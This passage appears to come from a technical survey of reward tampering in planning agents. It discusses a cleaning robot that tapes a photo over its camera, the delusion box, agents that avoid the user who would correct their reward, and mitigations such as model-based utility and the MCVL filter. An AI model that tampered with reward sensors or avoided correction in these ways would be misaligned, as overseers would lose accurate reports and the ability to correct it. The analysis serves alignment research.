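A test on a physical robot doesn't depend on the judge, and a policy that succeeds only in generated video will fail it. Zhu and colleagues tested WMPO on fitting a square piece over a stick with 5 mm of clearance. They trained the original policy on 200 demonstrations and then collected 128 attempts with it. In 30 trials each, the original policy succeeded 16 times (53%), a policy trained directly on the recorded attempts 18 times (60%), and WMPO 21 times (70%). Chance could easily explain these differences.

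Xiao and colleagues tested four tasks with 10 recorded attempts for each. The success rate for clearing a table rose from 20% to 30%. For putting a toy in a cabinet, it rose from 30% to 50% with a green toy, from 30% to 40% with a red one and from 20% to 50% with an orange one. The rates are all multiples of 10, so they may come from ten trials per task, which would make each gain one to three extra successes.

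## Whether a planning agent comes to want the reward signal itself

When the cup robot's predictor overrated a tilted cup, the real reward was 0 and retraining lowered the prediction. That correction worked because the recorded reward was right. If the robot can make the recorded reward come out as 1 without doing the task, the predictor may predict the recorded rewards perfectly, and training on more of this data will reinforce its high predictions for behavior that doesn't accomplish the task.

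### Two readings of one log

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with a camera on the ceiling. At every step, a program checks the camera image and logs a reward of 1 if the floor looks clean and 0 if it doesn't. The camera worked throughout the logged period, so a 1 always coincided with a clean floor. The log therefore fits two readings equally well. A reward of 1 could mean that the floor is clean (the task reading) or that the program logged a 1 (the signal reading).

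The robot needs 40 steps to clean the floor but only five to tape a photo of a clean floor over the lens. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step afterwards, the two readings give these returns:

| Plan | Task reading | Signal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 95.1 |
| Cover the camera, then clean | 63.6 | 95.1 |

A planner that follows the task reading ranks cleaning first, while one that follows the signal reading prefers covering the camera because that is faster. A planner that gives weight $q$ to the signal reading and the rest to the task reading prefers covering to cleaning if $q$ is above 0.70. But it prefers the plan in the last row to plain cleaning once $q$ passes about 0.10, because that plan delays the clean floor by only five steps and secures the recorded reward either way. So a fairly small weight on the signal reading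 is enough to lead to tampering. The floor still gets clean in that case, but nobody can check it through the camera.

The logged data can't determine what $q$ should be. A designer could cover the camera on purpose and enter a 0 by hand. That would rule out the idea that reward means a clean-looking image, but not the idea that reward means a 1 in the log, which fits every label anyone could enter. If the robot covers the camera while exploring, the program records a 1 even though the floor is dirty. Retraining on that step raises the predicted reward for covering cameras, so the loop that corrected the tilted cup now makes this error worse.

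In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. They find that the agent can never tell whether its goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has an incentive to intervene in how it gets its reward.

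Cohen and colleagues say the argument needs a few assumptions about an advanced agent planning in an unknown environment. The table suggests some of them. The agent has to give the signal reading real weight, it has to be able to intervene, and what it seems to gain by intervening has to exceed what it loses. In an article for The Decoder, they draw the much stronger conclusion that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion also requires the agent to be able to stop people from taking the photo off the lens.

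The main objection is that an irrefutable hypothesis can still be improbable. Data never fully determine how a network generalises, yet trained networks do generalise in particular ways. A reward predictor might never represent the recording program, so $q$ could be close to 0. But this objection gives no reason to expect the task reading either, and nobody has a reliable way to measure $q$ in a trained network.

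### The delusion box

An older argument assumes that the agent's goal is the number it receives, so it does not depend on ambiguity. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled their agents on AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. They placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's inputs. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program that determines how the box alters the next observation.

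Let $P$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Programming the box to output 1 is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the world pays the maximum whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r} .$$

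The threshold is 67% for an average reward of 0.5 and 91% for an average reward of 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the confidence it needs.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about two other agents. One pursues a goal defined by its observations, which it can fake, and the other tries to predict its inputs, which it can make trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it can't learn about the rest of the world from a box it has programmed itself. In another variant, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simple special case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because losing that code would end the stream of perfect rewards.

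They argue for most of this without fully proving it. A bigger limitation is that the result follows almost directly from defining utility as a function of the inputs. It also concerns an agent that considers every possible environment, whereas a planner with a learned world model can choose the box only if its model represents what the box does.

### Utility computed from the model's state

If the trouble comes from scoring observations, one could score the world that the observations describe. This is the proposal of Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first infers a model $q_0$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's internal states $z$:

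$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h,z) .$$

Putting a photo over the lens changes the image but leaves the floor dirty. If the model represents this, the predicted state still contains a dirty floor and the plan scores 0.

Hibbard supports the idea with two worked examples. In the simpler one, the agent directly observes a true-or-false variable of the environment, which takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly, and it can overwrite its own observation of the variable. If it doesn't overwrite the observation, it knows the next value on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875. It therefore leaves its observations alone, because overwriting them would make it lose track of the variable and average 0.5.

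In both examples, the agent's utility depends on knowing something, so blinding itself would lower that utility. Hibbard notes that the incentive to keep observing disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has an accurate model, because it can predict everything without looking. Covering the camera would then neither lower nor raise its utility.

Hibbard also proves that such an agent won't switch to a utility function that rewards delusion. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The agent judges the switch by its present utility function, by which switching brings no gain.

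The proposal requires the designer to write a specification, such as "the floor is clean", before the agent has learned its model, and the specification may match nothing in that model. It also requires the model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than delusion, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply seems inadequate, because a planner that searches for high utility tends to select the states its model gets wrong, rather than reaching them by accident.

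Agents in the Dreamer family already follow half of Hibbard's proposal, since their reward predictor scores a latent state instead of an image. But the predictor is trained on the logged rewards. Even if the latent state correctly represented the dirty floor and the photo, the predictor could still assign a reward of 1 because the program would record a 1.

### Scoring futures with the current reward function

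*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering, which need different remedies. A robot could rewrite the program that computes the reward, or it could corrupt the program's input, for example by putting a picture in front of the camera.

For the first, they analyse *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber. The agent simulates future states and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. With $\Theta_t$ as the reward function in force at step $t$, the agent at step $k$ replaces the first sum below with the second:

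$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) .$$

If the cleaning robot could spend five steps rewriting the program to output 1,000 at every step, this plan would score about 95,100 points under the first sum (with the usual discount). It would score 0 under the second, because today's function gives no points for a dirty floor.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate two versions of the current-reward agent. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding, then collects both. A current-reward agent that anticipates how a new reward function would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting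 rocks. A current-reward agent that plans as if it will keep following its current function has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so its reward function gets corrected and it collects diamonds.

The guarantee for this last agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not later versions of itself. For the agent that anticipates changes, the analysis also assumes that the reward function contains no information about how the world works. Everitt and colleagues point out that these conditions can fail. For instance, if other agents can read the robot's reward function, the robot might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

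None of this deals with the photo, because the current program would register a clean floor and award 95.1 points. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine their approach with Hibbard's and compute rewards from the agent's beliefs about the world. This works if the beliefs represent progress on the task and the reward function interprets them correctly. If it misinterprets some belief states, the agent can still score well by reaching them. Training a model to predict observations also encourages it to track the dirty floor only if a later observation might reveal it, for example if the photo could fall off.

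An agent that plans with its current reward function can still exploit errors in that function if it is a learned predictor. Suppose the predictor mistakes a rug spread over the dirt for a clean floor, and spreading the rug takes five steps. The robot's current reward function gives the rug 95.1 points and cleaning 66.9, so the robot spreads the rug, without touching the program or the camera. Planning with the current function has removed an incentive worth about 95,000 points to rewrite the program, but left one worth 28 points to exploit the predictor. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

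The formula treats the state and the reward function as separate, but a world model trained on logged reward may not. If the logs include an edit to the reward program that raised the reward, the network can learn the edited program as a feature of the state that predicts higher reward. The agent would then have an incentive to edit the program, even though it scores every future with its current reward predictor, as the theory requires.

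### Plans that nobody has tried

Even a perfect source of reward doesn't rule out reward hacking. If the true reward comes from careful human judgement, it is too expensive to collect at every step, so designers train a reward model to imitate it, and that model will be wrong in some unfamiliar situations. A model-free agent usually has to encounter such an error by chance before it can learn to exploit it, whereas a planner can find one in its world model and exploit it on the first attempt.

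Retraining the reward model comes too late if the agent has already done irreversible damage. A capable planner might also predict the retraining. Its current reward model gives the corrected behaviour a lower score, so plans that avoid the correction can score higher, as they did for the agent that avoided the user and kept collecting rocks.

In an extreme case, a planner that can read the reward model's weights could use gradient ascent to find the highest-scoring states, then look for a way to reach them. When researchers do this with an image classifier, searching for the image it scores as most dog-like, they can get a strange pattern instead of a dog. It is uncertain whether high-scoring states of the world would be equally strange. More capable reward models may be robust enough that their highest-scoring state is close to a good one.

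The danger depends on whether the agent optimises reward through search as it plans or was only trained with reward. A tree search that adds up predicted rewards optimises them by construction, whatever its networks have learned. Training a policy, by contrast, strengthens the actions that came before reward. A cleaning robot's policy may therefore represent clean floors, or habits that lead to them, without representing reward at all. Such a policy may have no tendency to cover cameras, particularly if no rollout ever included a covered camera. For agents that combine search with trained networks, such as AlphaZero, people disagree about whether the system as a whole optimises reward.

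### Turner's case against rating plans

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against designing agents that search for plans an evaluator rates highly. Such an agent aims at the rating, so it will pass over the best honest plan if a single misleading one scores higher. The evaluator must therefore correctly rate every plan the search can produce, including plans that score well only because they mislead it, and this gets harder as the search improves. The optimiser's curse is a related statistical problem, but Turner objects to the design itself, because it sets the planner against the component that is supposed to guide it.

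Turner contrasts this with an agent that cares about the outcome and uses evaluations only to achieve it. A person who wants a clean house may misjudge a cleaning plan, but they don't search for the plan that would make the house seem cleanest. If they noticed that a plan appealed to them only because it exploited a blind spot in their judgment, they would reject it.

One reply is that the second agent also has to compare plans, and the learned estimates it relies on, even if they are called "values", have errors that a search could find. Defenders of Turner's view can answer that the agent needn't search all possible plans for the highest score. It can consider a few sensible ones and avoid lines of thought that it expects to mislead it. That seems right, but much of the safety then depends on limits to the agent's search rather than on its values, and designers can limit the search of a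 plan-rating agent as well.

A more practical reply is that people can already test and retrain evaluators, while nobody knows how to reliably train an agent to care about clean floors. Moderate search against an imperfect evaluator also often works. Dreamer 4 improved on its imitation policy that way, and in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gold reward rose before it fell. Turner's argument is strongest against unlimited search with a fixed evaluator, and it gives little guidance on how much search is safe.

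### Checking what an experience would teach

Current-reward planning was mostly theory until recently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a filter on training data. The method, MCVL, wraps a standard value-based learner and predicts how learning from each surprising experience would change the agent.

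Take the cleaning robot after it has covered the camera by accident. It receives a reward of 1, but its reward model, trained on honest data, predicted 0. The mismatch triggers a check:

1. MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies in a model of the environment for $n$ steps and scores them with the agent's present networks, which it freezes for the comparison. The score is
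$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n) ,$$
where $R_\psi$ is the learned reward model and $Q_\theta$ the learned value function.
3. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the episode.

Here the first copy learns to cover cameras. The current reward model assigns this behavior no value, so MCVL discards the step. This stops the loop in which retraining teaches the predictor to assign reward to tampering.

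Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with 10 training runs each. Every task included a way to collect reward without doing the job. For example, a robot arm got 50 extra points for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. A running cheetah got a bonus when its front dropped low at high speed, which imitated a faulty sensor. The ordinary learners exploited these rewards, while MCVL performed about as well on the real objective as agents trained on the true reward. On the simulated robots, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

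The forecast has to be long enough for the check to work. The check was unreliable when Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update, because by the time one update changed the policy, the reward model and value function already favoured the hack.

As a control, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training, removed the filter and let the agent learn from everything. This simpler agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the filter was often unnecessary. Its performance collapsed in one grid world, where MCVL's did not. In one run with a four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model. Its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. As in the rug example, the agent could not change its reward function and scored well by exploiting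 that function's errors.

### What the filter takes for granted

MCVL's guarantee depends on the frozen estimator. If its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for both copies, MCVL rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. With exact dynamics and enough rollouts,

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q ,$$

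where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. Most of the grid worlds used γ = 0.95 and $n$ = 30. A reward error of 0.05 and a value error of 1 then give an $\varepsilon$ of about 1, so a single accepted experience could cost up to 2 points when the maximum return is 20. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real loss to be smaller, because the same errors affect both copies and partly cancel. But the bound applies to each experience separately, and small losses could add up.

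The estimator is first trained on data that contain few or no hacks. For the robots, data from random behaviour were enough, because it rarely triggered the false rewards. For the grid worlds, the data had to come from versions with the loophole removed. In the grid world where Opryshko and colleagues varied the amount of this initial training, MCVL with no initial training did no better than the ordinary learner. If the initial data already reward a shortcut, the filter will let the agent pursue it.

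The scoring also needs an accurate world model. Nearly all the tests used the true dynamics. Only one environment, among the simplest grid worlds, was also tested with a learned model, and that version worked. In another grid world, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket makes them all look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when its transition model tracked the tomatoes' real state. This is the same requirement Hibbard had, and here the experimenters supplied the accurate model.

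The filter can also preserve an error. Suppose the cup robot's reward model wrongly gives 1 per step for a tilted cup. The robot tilts the cup and receives 0. A copy that learns from this goes back to steady walking, while the other copy keeps tilting. The frozen estimator scores walking at 50 and tilting at 100, so MCVL discards the experience that would have corrected the error. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated estimator can entrench bad preferences. Because the filter evaluates new rewards with the estimator it already has, it can't distinguish a false reward that would corrupt the estimator from a true one that would correct it.
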